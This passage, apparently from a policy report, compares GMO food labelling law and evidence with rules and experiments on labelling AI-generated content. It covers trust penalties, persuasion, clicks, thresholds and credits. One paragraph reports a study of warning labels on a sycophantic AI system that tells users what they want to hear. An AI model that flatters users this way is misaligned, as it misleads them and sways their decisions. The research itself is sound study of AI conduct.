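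Attention probably matters more. Experimenters put the label in front of people, often after removing the brand, as in the auctions. In Vermont the label was small print on a familiar box, and most people missed it. Lusk (2017), in *GMO labeling*, describes an experiment with Brandon McFadden in which people would pay less for food with a printed "contains" statement than for food with a code they had to scan to get the same information.

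Adalja and colleagues favour the alternative explanation that shoppers who wanted to avoid GM cereal were already buying boxes with a non-GMO label, so they didn't need the new label. In most experiments, by contrast, people can tell the products apart only by the label. But Kim and colleagues found that using "contains" labels alongside "non-GMO" ones strengthened the preference for non-GM food. So existing labels may explain the Vermont result only in combination with the fact that few people noticed the new ones.

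The big cereal companies had announced nationwide labels, so shoppers in Maine could see the same boxes as shoppers in Vermont. Comparing the two states in the cereal study therefore shows whether the law's arrival made Vermonters respond more strongly, but it can't isolate the effect of the labels themselves. To address this, Adalja and colleagues also compared Vermont with itself before and after, and again found no change.

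Some of the boxes may not have carried labels. Adalja and colleagues relied on company announcements, but Thomas and colleagues say that visits to shops suggested Kellogg's still hadn't labelled its GM products in November 2018. If so, the finding of no effect partly reflects products that had no labels. The estimate is also imprecise. Over six months, the share of GM cereals in Vermont rose by 1.7 percentage points relative to Maine, with a margin of error of nearly four points either way. This rules out a collapse in sales, but not a two-point fall in share.

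Food manufacturers can react to labels as well as consumers. Thomas and colleagues cite research by Colin Carter and Aleks Schaefer on sugar, which in the US comes from GM beets or non-GM cane. Manufacturers responded to Vermont's law by switching from beet to cane, and beet sugar came to sell at a 13% discount. Manufacturers who expect stigma can therefore lower the value of a labelled ingredient even if few shoppers would have minded it. Studies that measure only what shoppers choose from the shelf will miss this effect.

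### Were the voluntary labels enough?

Adalja and colleagues conclude that voluntary non-GMO labels "may have provided an efficient disclosure mechanism" without a mandate. Sales of food with these labels exceeded $26 billion in 2019, according to Chicago Booth's *Why the New Federal GMO Food Labels Are Unlikely to Affect Sales*. Many shoppers were evidently finding and using the labels.

The conclusion is reasonable for people who were determined to avoid GM food, but much less well supported for everyone else. Sales can stay the same because shoppers already know what they are buying, or because they neither know nor notice, and checkout data can't distinguish the two. A system that served a small group of careful shoppers well could leave most buyers with false beliefs about the other boxes. Testing whether buyers' trust was informed would require asking them what they thought was in the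 cereal.

The voluntary labels also owed some of their success to the campaigns for compulsory ones. If the debate about mandates taught shoppers to look for "non-GMO", products with that label might not have sold as well without that debate. GM labelling is voluntary in Canada, but this has not ended demand for a mandate. Malla, Klein and Forestell (2026), in *Mandatory or voluntary labeling of genetically modified foods*, report that 20 years of polls there have consistently found more than 80% support for compulsory labels.

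By the time of the cereal study, the Non-GMO Project had verified over 60,000 products using supplier records and laboratory tests. The "Human Authored" registers are much smaller and rely on authors' signatures, so the Vermont evidence can't show that voluntary claims would be enough for books.

Malla and colleagues suggest that labels may not correct mistaken fears unless they come with an explanation. The auction results only partly support this, since critics' claims made conventional shoppers bid less. A neutral explanation would presumably do better, but those experiments didn't test one.

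### Organic as a bundle of claims

Shoppers who want to avoid GM food can also buy organic. The US organic standard forbids GM ingredients and most synthetic pesticides, so the word "organic" covers several claims about what is absent. Fan, Stevens and Thomas treated organic food as a natural substitute for GM products, and organic sales rose during Vermont's labelling month.

If shoppers know that organic food is already non-GMO, a "non-GMO" label should add little to an organic product. In Lusk and McFadden's experiment with over 1,100 Americans, people would indeed pay about the same premium for a product with both labels as for a product with either one alone. Similarly, Zheng, Wen and colleagues (2022) found in *Can the Part Replace the Whole?* that "organic" and "pesticide-free" labels on green tea partly substituted for each other, and that people would pay more for "organic", the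 broader claim.

But many shoppers misunderstand what the organic label covers. In the American experiment, according to the blog Daily Intake, people would pay 35 cents more for a box of granola bars with the "Non-GMO Project" label than for one labelled as containing GM ingredients, but only 9 cents more for an organic box. For apples, the premiums were 35 and 40 cents respectively. Organic granola bars can't contain GM ingredients either, so some people either didn't know this or disliked something else about organic granola bars. Utah State University Extension's *Does Consumer Knowledge of Organic Production Standards Influence Demand* describes a related worry, that "non-GMO" labels could take sales from organic food because some shoppers don't know that organic food is non-GMO.

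Shoppers who make this mistake think "organic" promises less than it does, which costs organic farmers sales but doesn't deceive anyone about GM ingredients. Readers may make the opposite mistake with the "Human Authored" mark and think it covers a book's pictures as well as its text.

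## What an AI label does to trust, persuasion and sales

Shoppers in Vermont could easily miss a GM label, and checkout data couldn't show what they believed about the food. Experiments on AI labels avoid both problems. Researchers show different people the same story, picture or advert under different labels and ask what they think of it. A disclosure penalty is the drop in trust, liking or sales when the same content is labelled as made using AI.

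An AI label can affect several judgements separately, so there isn't a single penalty. Suppose a newspaper puts "AI-generated" above an article about a council's budget. A reader might believe that a chatbot wrote it and still trust the figures. She might doubt the figures but still be persuaded that the council should spend less. She might also enjoy the article less, or think worse of the newspaper.

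### Whether the label registers

People have to notice a label before it can affect them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, told participants that an AI model had written a message, and 94.6% believed that it had. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, put an author line above a 200-word story, and 14% of participants later failed a question about who wrote it. Adena and colleagues found that captions under AI pictures did little to help people recognise them as AI-made.

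Platforms can make labels even less visible. In *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, Sørensen quotes the researcher Michael Wessel, who says that by Meta's own figures only around 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. More people must have seen the labels than engaged with them, but most experiments still make labels far more prominent than Meta does, so their results are best read as the effects of labels that people notice.

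### Whether the content seems true

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people. In the first, Americans saw 16 headlines, eight written by people and eight by ChatGPT. Half of the 16 were true. Depending on their group, participants saw no labels, correct AI labels, incomplete or mistaken AI labels, or the word "False" on the false headlines.

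A correct AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of AI headlines by 0.21 points on a six-point scale. It lowered ratings of true headlines about as much as false ones, so it didn't help people tell them apart. Wrongly labeling human-written headlines as AI lowered their ratings by a similar amount. The effect was modest compared with the 1.32-point gap between participants' ratings of true and false headlines, and a "False" label lowered ratings roughly three times as much as an AI label.

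Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than human headlines for the same stories, so the label brought the AI headlines down to about the level of unlabelled human ones.

In the second experiment, with about 3,000 Americans and Britons, Altay and Gilardi explained to some participants what "AI-generated" meant. The label had no detectable effect when participants were told that AI had only polished a journalist's article or had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. When they were told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, the penalty was about as large as when they got no explanation. People who see a label without an explanation apparently assume that AI did everything. That assumption will often be close to the truth under the EU's rule, which exempts reviewed text, but not under the broader New York bill.

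*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* reports a mid-2024 test on a random sample of 3,861 British adults, which represents the public better than the online volunteers in most such studies. Participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, on a page that looked like the BBC's. For half of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on general concern about misinformation.

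The label did less damage among the half of participants who had first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI, although the researchers had expected the explanation to make it more damaging. Their estimates imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. Some of the penalty therefore seems to come from unfamiliarity with AI rather than a settled view that it gets facts wrong.

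### Whether it still persuades

Gallegos and colleagues tested whether an AI label makes text less persuasive, as slightly lower trust would suggest, and found no such effect. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an "expert AI model" had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

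The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of just under two points. The label could have removed at most about a fifth of the messages' effect, and may have removed none.

Participants also judged the message equally accurate under every label, unlike readers of headlines. The word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI. Gallegos and colleagues also suggest that messages based on facts and logic persuade people regardless of who wrote them. A headline gives readers much less to assess, so they may rely more on its source.

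Other evidence is mixed. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a review by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. The review found no difference between AI and human communicators in their effect on attitudes or behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing what people said they intended to do.

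Even an explicit warning may not protect people from an AI system's influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI system that tells users what they want to hear. A basic AI notice made no detectable difference to how people saw the system. Warnings about its flattery reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced people.

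These results are discouraging for governments that hope labels will weaken AI propaganda, because people can know that a machine wrote an argument and still be persuaded by it. But accepting a sound argument from a machine isn't a mistake. The messages in the Gallegos experiment had their factual errors corrected, so the experiment can't show whether a label would help people resist a dishonest message.

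### Trust in the person who discloses

People may accept a text and still think less of whoever used AI to produce it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann studied this in 13 experiments with over 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

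Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. With the headlines, by contrast, a similar explanation removed the penalty. Human review gives readers a reason to trust a headline's facts, but clients may still feel that a designer took a shortcut.

Schilke and Reimann report in *The transparency dilemma* that disclosing AI use reduced trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. A mandate would therefore reduce trust in everyone who obeyed it, while people who broke the rule would avoid that penalty unless someone found out.

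Trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves. Even so, disclosure is the better choice only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose a designer loses 20 points of trust by disclosing and 30 by being exposed. Staying silent then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two in three. If the law added a fine that hurt as much as losing another 70 points, the threshold would fall to one in five.

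### Clicks and likes

Anindya Ghose and colleagues at New York University and Emory University compared adverts made by human experts with adverts that AI had modified or created from scratch. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that adverts made entirely by AI drew up to 19% more clicks than the experts' adverts, but disclosing the use of AI reduced clicks by 31.5%.

The research combined a laboratory experiment with a field study. Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025) attributes the 19% gain to the field study. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* says the 31.5% fall also comes from the field study, which used Google's banner advert network, and is measured against unlabelled human-made adverts, not against the same AI adverts without a label.

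If the 31.5% fall is measured against human adverts, it understates how much disclosure reduces clicks on AI adverts. For every 100 clicks on human adverts, the best unlabelled AI adverts would get 119 and disclosed ones about 69, a fall of 42%. If the 31.5% is instead a fall from the AI adverts' own rate, disclosed ones would get about 82 clicks. On either reading, AI adverts did better than human ones only when the use of AI was not disclosed.

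Advertisers can also lose out without a label if people recognise AI work. *AI Disguise* analyses more than 16 billion showings of display adverts from over 7,000 advertisers. AI-generated images drew more clicks than human-made ones, but only if they didn't look like AI. The data come from an advertising platform's normal operation, not a randomised experiment, so other differences between the adverts may explain part of the gap.

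Sørensen describes two online experiments by Freya Seeger, Michael Wessel and Christiane Lehrer of Copenhagen Business School, with almost 700 participants. They tested identical social media posts labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. The table shows how much lower emotional engagement was for posts with either AI label than for those with the human label.

| Type of post | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
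|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset | About 24 percentage points | About 46 percentage points |
| Informative, such as an explanation of a product | About 13 percentage points | About 27 percentage points |

People minded AI less when it assisted than when it created the content, and less in product descriptions than in posts about personal moments. Showing the label only after people had seen an AI-enhanced emotional post reduced the loss by about 13 points, but the delay didn't help posts that AI had generated entirely. The EU's first-exposure rule would forbid this delay for a deepfake.

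These figures probably overstate a mandate's effect on engagement, because part of the gap may come from the "human-created" label raising engagement, and ordinary human posts don't carry that label. The evidence is also inconsistent. *Unspectacular Feed* cites another study in which a label didn't significantly change reported engagement. Where engagement does fall, makers have a reason not to disclose, as *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) points out, even though users generally say they want labels.

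### What people will pay for human work

In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work.

How an AI label affects readers' behaviour is less clear. In Stuff's *People prefer stories written by humans* (2025), two researchers describe asking ChatGPT to write a short story in the style of the novelist Jason Brown, then testing it on over 650 people. Participants said they preferred stories by humans, but most put as much time and money into reading the story when it carried an AI label as when it didn't.

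*Creative destruction* (2026) describes an experimental market for games designed by people or by AI. Disclosing a game's designer had no detectable effect on what consumers would pay. They preferred the AI games even when the researchers made it very clear that no human had helped produce them. Consumers might still pay more for a favourite author's next novel, because they feel little personal connection to a stranger who designs a game.

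In music, the effect depends on the genre. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) describes research in which people enjoyed and even preferred AI songs, but changed their preferences when they learned where the songs came from. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* reviews an experiment in which an AI-composer label lowered liking for classical excerpts but didn't consistently lower it for electronic music. Listeners may already expect machines to play a part in electronic music.

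### A penalty for AI or a premium for people

People may rate AI-labelled work below human-labelled work because the AI label lowers their rating, because the human label raises it, or both. Separating the two effects requires a third group that sees no label. Todasco and Cesare ran such a test, randomly assigning American participants to read one of two stories by the AI model Claude, credited to an AI, to an invented human author or to no one. They analysed answers from 254 of them.

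| | AI label | No author line | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, 1–7 | 4.52 | 4.37 | 4.72 |
| Estimated time to write the story | 6 minutes | 75 minutes | 148 minutes |

None of the differences in ratings was statistically significant. The sample was too small to detect a small penalty, but the unlabelled story scored lowest, which simple dislike of AI wouldn't explain. The label had a much clearer effect on estimates of effort. People who felt negative about AI were less willing to recommend the story when it was labelled as AI-written than when it was labelled as human-written, while people who felt very positive showed no such difference.

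Gallegos and colleagues also had three groups. The human label shifted opinion one point more than the AI label did, a difference that could easily be chance. Among participants who believed the label they saw, the gap was 1.8 points and close to statistical significance. The gap was larger among older people, at about three points.

*Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) provides the best evidence of a premium for human-made content. It compared persuasive content from human experts, AI and combinations of the two. According to MIT Sloan, when people knew the source, they favoured human-created content but showed no aversion to AI-generated content.

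The effect of a label also depends on what people assume when they see none. Suppose a reader would pay $10 for a novel if she knew a person wrote it and $8 if she knew AI did. If she thinks an unlabelled novel has a 20% chance of being AI, she will pay $9.60 for it. An AI label then lowers the price she will pay by $1.60, while a believable human-made claim raises it by 40 cents. If she thinks the chance is 80%, she will pay $8.40, so the AI label lowers the price by 40 cents and the human-made claim raises it by $1.60.

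Her tastes are the same in both cases. If *g* is the gap between the two prices and *s* is the probability she assigns to AI authorship, the penalty is (1 − *s*)*g* and the premium is *sg*. Real readers are already unsure about authorship. In the Gallegos experiment, 39% of people who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest didn't know.

As AI work spreads and people come to expect it, an AI label should cost sellers less, and a human-made claim should earn them more. Wessel similarly predicts that a flood of cheap AI posts may make human ones more valuable. This would help a claims-only regime by giving honest makers more reason to claim their work is human-made. It would also give dishonest makers more reason to make that claim falsely, so policing would have to improve as the premium grew.

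### When the penalty is a mistake

One way to tell whether buyers penalize AI-labeled work by mistake or out of a legitimate preference is to ask whether they would still penalize it if they knew exactly how it was made.

Much of the penalty on headlines labelled as AI-generated disappeared when Altay and Gilardi explained that a journalist had written the article or supplied its sources. In their experiment, human and AI headlines were equally likely to be true, so people were wrong to believe the labelled ones less, though they had no way of knowing that. Outside the experiment, a reader may have good reason for doubt. If 95% of the claims in a newspaper's ordinary articles were correct but only 85% of those in its unreviewed AI articles, she should trust claims in the labelled articles about ten percentage points less.

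With art and fiction, the penalty more often reflects a preference. Readers who thought Todasco and Cesare's story had taken longer to write tended to enjoy it more, and those who saw the AI label correctly assumed it had taken very little time. AIhub's *A backlash against AI imagery in ads may have begun* (2025) explains that people often value an object more if they believe it carries traces of a person's intention or history. Someone can prefer her grandmother's handwritten recipe to a perfect copy without being wrong about any fact.

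Reflection can strengthen this preference. In an experiment reported in *Where does the bias begin?*, people rated artworks with a human label 0.45 points higher than artworks with an AI label when the researchers encouraged them to think about deep meaning, but only 0.11 points higher when they judged more automatically. A careless error would normally shrink with more thought, so the preference is probably not just carelessness. People who look for meaning in an artwork may want to know that a person intended it.

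Some people who dislike AI art enjoy it without knowing it. *Beauty Is Human* analyses an online test in which people judged 50 pictures and named a favourite. In every group, including the respondents most negative about AI art, at least a third chose an AI picture that they believed a human had made. A label might have spoiled the picture for them, but it would also have let those who dislike AI art act on that preference.

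A single rating can reflect both a preference and a mistake. A viewer may prefer portraits made by humans, but she is wrong if she thinks the same brushstrokes are clumsier because of an AI label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* notes that most label studies rely on what people report afterwards, which can't show whether a label changed what they saw or only what they were willing to say.

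Lower trust in people who disclose AI use also seems only partly justified. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) traces it to three impressions: that using AI is unusual, that the user is less committed to the work, and that the result is less authentically the user's own. Unusual behavior is a poor reason to distrust someone. A professor who leaves grading to AI may be giving students less attention, so some loss of trust may be fair, but it is harder to justify for someone who only used AI to correct spelling.

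People's reactions can also depend on why AI was used. *Unspectacular Feed* cites research by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when the explanation was protecting someone's privacy than when it was saving money. The images still reduced trust in the news organisation compared with photographs. But a label that gave the reason would let readers know whether an editor used AI to protect a witness or to avoid paying a photographer.

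### Whether the penalty will fade

The part of the penalty that comes from novelty should fade as AI use becomes ordinary. The British experiment supports this, since a few sentences about generative AI shrank the fall in perceived accuracy. But familiarity may not remove the whole penalty. Schilke and Reimann found that people with favourable attitudes to technology still lost trust, though less than others did, and Reimann says the loss persisted among people who often used AI themselves. University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* says it is unclear whether the penalty will fade.

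Comparing studies over time doesn't settle whether the effect of AI labels is shrinking. Altay and Gilardi's label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.21 points in 2023 and by 0.12 in 2024, but the later experiment used fewer headlines, slightly different wording and British as well as American participants. The Copenhagen experiments, published in 2026, still found large losses.

A label's effect should also depend on which works carry it. If careful publishers use the EU's exception for reviewed text, the articles with labels will mostly be unchecked ones, and readers will be right to trust them less. Under a broad rule like New York's, careful and careless authors would have to include the same notice. If most novels were made with some AI, readers would learn little about quality from the notice and should stop treating it as a warning, though people who wanted a book made without any AI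 could still use it.

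## How much AI use should count

To keep an AI notice informative, lawmakers have to decide how much AI use should trigger it and what counts as evidence of that use. American food regulators have faced two similar questions about sugar.

Most American sugar beets are genetically modified (GM), but refining removes almost all of the plant's DNA. A process standard, which depends on how a thing was made, requires a label on sugar from GM beets whether or not any modified genetic material remains. A detectability standard requires a label only if a test can find that material in the finished sugar. A rule can also depend on whether the material is present in the sugar, even if no available test can find it.

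### Undetectable sugar

In 2016 Congress required disclosure on food that "contains" modified genetic material. In 2018 the US Department of Agriculture decided that food with no detectable modified material contained none, and was therefore exempt. According to the legal researcher Eichenberger, a manufacturer could qualify for the exemption by using a non-GM crop, by using a refining process already shown to make the material undetectable, or by testing the food. The law firm Covington lists refined oil and sugar as examples of exempt products.

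Grocers and campaign groups sued, and in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (2025) three federal appeal judges on the Ninth Circuit unanimously held that the department had misread the law. They reasoned that in ordinary English a food contains whatever is in it, even if a test can't detect it, and that every test has a limit below which it finds nothing. The department argued that courts never demand certainty, so proof that the material was undetectable should be enough. The judges replied that the department had acknowledged in its own rule that an insensitive test could miss material that was there. The rule also let a manufacturer keep using an approved refining process without further tests, even if someone later invented a better test.

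But the judges didn't give the grocers the process standard they wanted. The 2016 law requires the department to decide how much modified material makes a food "bioengineered", so the department may exempt small amounts and could even set the threshold at a test's limit of detection. The judges couldn't uphold the existing exemption on that basis, because the department hadn't relied on this power when it wrote the rule.

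Refined sugar could therefore stay unlabelled, but for a different reason. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape* (2026), the government told the district court that the department had made a minor error and "could adopt the same rule on remand". But the department would now have to defend an amount as too small to matter, instead of claiming there was none.

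The Ninth Circuit also ordered an end to disclosing GM ingredients only through a QR code or a number that shoppers could text. The department's own study had found that digital links didn't give shoppers adequate access. Begley and Schultz (2026) report in *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline* that the district court has since set that date for ending both options and the exemption for undetectable material.

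The department had promised to propose a new definition in summer 2026 and finish it by the end of the year. On 24 August it was still planning the proposal. If no replacement is in force by January 2028, manufacturers will have to follow the old rule without the exemption.

### Text without a trace

Once someone has copied AI text out of a chatbot and edited it, the text may carry no reliable sign of where it came from. A law that applied only to detectable AI text would exempt much of it, and would exempt skilled editors more often than careless ones.

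But AI text contains no equivalent of modified DNA, which is either present in a food or absent. The sentence "The ship left at dawn" is the same whether a novelist or a chatbot wrote it, so only its history can make it AI text. Refining sugar removes the modified DNA that some shoppers want to avoid, but rewording AI text until it passes a detector removes only the evidence of AI use, and a reader who wanted a human author still doesn't have one.

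A detectability standard for books would also change as detectors change. A novel might lawfully go on sale without a label and need one a year later, after the publisher had printed the covers.

The EU already has a cut-off for hidden marks, based on what software can detect. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the Code of Practice requires watermarks only in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so a shorter passage may have no mark at all. A writer who asked a chatbot for a novel one short paragraph at a time could end up with an unmarked book.

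A process standard avoids these problems but depends on honest records. Food companies have such records because ingredients change hands. The farmer, the refiner and the manufacturer each have paperwork about the same beets, and the 2016 law lets the department audit manufacturers' records. A novelist working alone has no such chain of paperwork. Her chatbot account may hold a history, but she can delete it, and it won't show which passages she used.

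Even organisations may keep few records. Under the EU Code, publishers that rely on the exception for reviewed text must name who has editorial responsibility and document how they organise reviews. Freshfields notes that they don't have to record each review. This saves newsrooms a lot of paperwork, but a regulator asking about one article may find no record of whether anyone read it.

Rules for text would probably work better if they defined AI use by how the text was written and treated detection as one kind of evidence. A watermark in a manuscript would then help prove that the author used AI, but she couldn't call the book human-made just because it had no watermark.

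### Why food percentages don't transfer

Food and trade rules draw their lines in several ways.

| Rule | Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US "bioengineered" label | No label for up to 5% | Accidental or unavoidable GM content in each ingredient |
| EU GM label | No label for up to 0.9% | Accidental or unavoidable GM content in each ingredient |
| US organic labels | 100% for "100 percent organic", 95% for "organic", 70% for "made with organic" ingredients | Organic share of the ingredients, excluding water and salt |
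| "Made in USA" | "All or virtually all" | Parts, materials and processing |

The two GM tolerances cover accidental contamination, such as pollen blown in from a neighbour's field or traces left in shared machinery. The Ninth Circuit notes that the Department of Agriculture rejected a similar 5% allowance for GM ingredients that manufacturers add on purpose. The EU goes further and requires a label on oil pressed from GM soya even when no test can detect GM material in it.

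A similar tolerance would help a publisher whose freelance illustrator secretly used an image generator, but it would do little for most writers, who know when they are using a chatbot. The Not by AI badge's 10% allowance is more generous than either food rule because it permits deliberate use.

It is also unclear what a percentage of AI use would measure. In food, an ingredient's percentage is its share of the total weight. Suppose an AI editing tool changes one word in half of the 6,000 sentences in a 90,000-word novel. The tool has supplied about 3% of the words but altered 50% of the sentences. If a chatbot had instead devised the whole plot and the author had written every sentence, the chatbot's share of the words would be zero, though many readers would think it had contributed more than the editing tool.

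The share of a photograph changed by AI is also a poor measure of how misleading the change is. Extending the sky might change a third of the pixels without misleading anyone, while adding a gun to a protester's hand might change only 1%.

"All or virtually all" may be easier to adapt, because it leaves room for judgement. In applying it, the FTC considers how much of the manufacturing cost arises in the US and how far removed any foreign content is from the finished product. By analogy, a chatbot that answered a novelist's questions about sailing ships would be further removed from her book than one that wrote a chapter. The drawback is that makers can't always tell in advance whether they meet the standard.

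### Spell-checkers, translators and rewritten drafts

The EU also chose a verbal test. The European Commission (2026) says editing stops being "standard" when it materially changes the content in ways that affect its "meaning, style or intent". The table compares how that test and three other sets of rules treat common uses of AI. "Probably" marks cases that the wording doesn't clearly settle.

| Use of AI | EU hidden mark | New York bill | Telling Amazon | "Human Authored" mark (US) |
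|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checking | Not required | Probably no label | Not required | Allowed |
| Translation | Not required | Probably a label | Required | Probably not allowed |
| Noise removal | Not required | Probably no label | Not required | Not covered, since the mark is for text |
| Outlining | Required on the AI's outline, but not on a book that a person writes from it | Unclear | Not required | Allowed only "at a very high level" |
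| AI draft that a person rewrites | Required on the draft | Label | Required | Probably not allowed |

The rules disagree most about translation. A translator chooses every word of a translated novel, so Amazon treats an AI translation as AI-generated. The EU exempts AI translations because the meaning is supposed to stay the same. The exemption is reasonable for a rule against deception, but it doesn't help a reader who cares about prose.

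EU officials changed their minds about this within months. The draft Guidelines, as Covington summarised them, treated AI translation and the colouring of black-and-white pictures as substantive changes that required a mark, but the final version exempts both. Neither technology had changed much in the meantime, so makers can't work out which uses need a mark just by understanding what their tools do.

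The EU's test also counts a change in style as a change in substance. A tool that corrects a novelist's commas is exempt, but one that rewrites her paragraphs in a livelier style should mark its output, even if the plot doesn't change.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Meta ran into trouble in 2024 when it used one label for widely different amounts of AI use. In April, the company announced that it would put "Made with AI" on photos created with AI tools (Leibowicz, 2024, *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*). Within months, users were complaining that the label appeared on real photographs after minor edits, such as using generative fill to extend a background.

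Leibowicz thinks the likely cause was Meta's adoption of C2PA, the standard for provenance records. If so, the records may have been accurate, because a photographer had used an AI tool and her software had recorded it. Meta's mistake was turning that record into a phrase that most people would take to mean AI had made the picture.

Meta changed the wording to "AI info" and suggested that it would consider how much AI editing had been done. In September 2024 it moved the notice for content that was only edited with AI into a menu on the post, while keeping a visible label on content that it detected as fully generated. The new wording made fewer photographers look as if they had faked their work, but it also gave viewers less information. People had to open a menu to learn about an edit, much as shoppers had to scan a QR code to learn about GM corn.

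Leibowicz also objects to judging content by how much it was edited, because a deepfake of President Biden cursing might need AI to supply only a single word.

### One novel under three sets of rules

Suppose an author asks a chatbot about eighteenth-century sailing ships, then writes a historical novel herself. She runs the manuscript through an AI editing tool and accepts its spelling corrections and its rewrites of 200 of her 6,000 sentences.

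The New York bill would probably require a notice on the book's cover, since AI wrote some of the sentences. Buyers would see the same notice on a novel that a chatbot wrote from start to finish. If the author had accepted only the spelling corrections, the remaining question would be whether using AI for research counts. Congress settled a similar question for food by deciding that meat isn't bioengineered just because the animal ate genetically modified feed. The same reasoning would exempt an author who learned about rigging from a chatbot and described it in her own words, but books have no rule that clear.

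The Authors Guild's rules allow the spelling corrections and probably the research. The author has to decide for herself whether the 200 rewritten sentences, 3% of the total, count as minor AI use. The book probably doesn't qualify for the Canadian programme, which bans AI-generated text.

A scrupulous author would give up both marks over those sentences, but a more relaxed author with the same manuscript might sign the American declaration in good faith. In borderline cases, the mark partly reflects how strictly an author interprets the rules.

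### Errors at the border

A mandatory label is less informative when it covers minor AI use. Among 1,000 novels like those Chakrabarty and colleagues studied, about 170 would contain some AI text, but no more than a quarter, and 200 would contain more. A label for any AI text would cover all 370, and 54% of those would be more than a quarter AI. Suppose the law also covered using AI for research or spelling, and half of the other 630 novelists had done so. The label would then appear on 685 novels, of which only 29% would be more than a quarter AI. A buyer would learn very little from it, since 20% of all 1,000 novels are more than a quarter AI.

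A higher threshold would fix this, but the novels with a little AI-generated text would go unlabelled, and authors would have a reason to keep their AI use just below it.

Under a claims-only regime, the 170 novels with a little AI text can't honestly be called human-made, so they look the same to readers as the 200 with a lot. Authors who used a little AI have no simple claim that would set their books apart, so they may push certifiers to relax the rules. Each concession would make the mark less useful to readers who want no AI at all.

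American food law handles borderline cases by setting one threshold for requiring a label and another for allowing a claim. The Ninth Circuit points out that a company may not call a food "non-GMO" merely because it doesn't need a "bioengineered" label. A bag of refined beet sugar can therefore be exempt from the label without qualifying for the claim. Similar rules for AI would let a government exempt trivial uses from mandatory labels without letting everyone who is exempt call their work human-made. "Made in USA" law also allows honest qualified claims, such as "Made in USA with imported parts". The historical novelist is likewise free to print "Written by a person, edited with AI" on her book.

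### Grades and credits

Qualified statements like hers are a simple form of graded label. Freshfields reports that the first draft of the EU's Code would have required deployers to classify their content as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted". The final Code made this distinction optional, which spares publishers disputes about which category a picture belongs in.

There is some evidence that people understand such distinctions. In Altay and Gilardi's experiment and in the Copenhagen ones, people penalised AI assistance less than full AI authorship. But these experiments used only a few clearly different categories. Readers are much less likely to be able to make sense of the difference between 20% and 30% AI.

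Credits give more detail by stating what AI did. *Unspectacular Feed*, a paper by MIT researchers, describes a social media feed they built that let creators mark the generated parts of an image, explain why they used AI, and attach source pictures and prompts. Viewers could blur the generated parts and look at a creator's past disclosures. The study tested the feed with 15 creators and 15 viewers, using images related to the conflict between the US and Iran.

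Creators reported that the credits helped them explain their decisions precisely, and viewers reported becoming more aware of partly edited images. Approving of a disclosure didn't consistently make viewers trust what the image showed. This is encouraging, because an honest account of how someone made a picture doesn't prove that the event it shows happened. But the 30 people in this study about AI images were probably paying far more attention than someone casually scrolling would.

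Before building the system, the researchers interviewed six other people and learned why creators might not fill in the credits. One, who made finance posts, used generative fill to fit pictures to a layout and had never disclosed it. This creator feared that viewers would see an AI label, assume the whole post was generated and scroll past. After discussing how people could misuse routine edits, the creator became less sure that such edits should be exempt. Another participant considered prompts private creative work. Participants also worried that a "human-made" credit would have vague categories and that creators would use it strategically.

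More detail can also hurt the maker. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an experiment in which detailed disclosures on news articles led people to check sources more but reduced their trust and subscriptions, even though they said they preferred detail. A news outlet that voluntarily describes its AI use in full may therefore lose subscribers to one that discloses nothing.

A short credit for each part of a work would be a reasonable compromise. The illustrated fantasy novel could carry "Text: human. Cover: human. Illustrations: AI", which a buyer can read in a few seconds, and nobody would have to calculate a percentage. This works less well for the historical novel, where the human and AI contributions are in the same sentences. "Text: human, edited with AI" would be true of that novel, but also of one in which the tool had rewritten half the sentences.

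## How false claims and missing labels are caught

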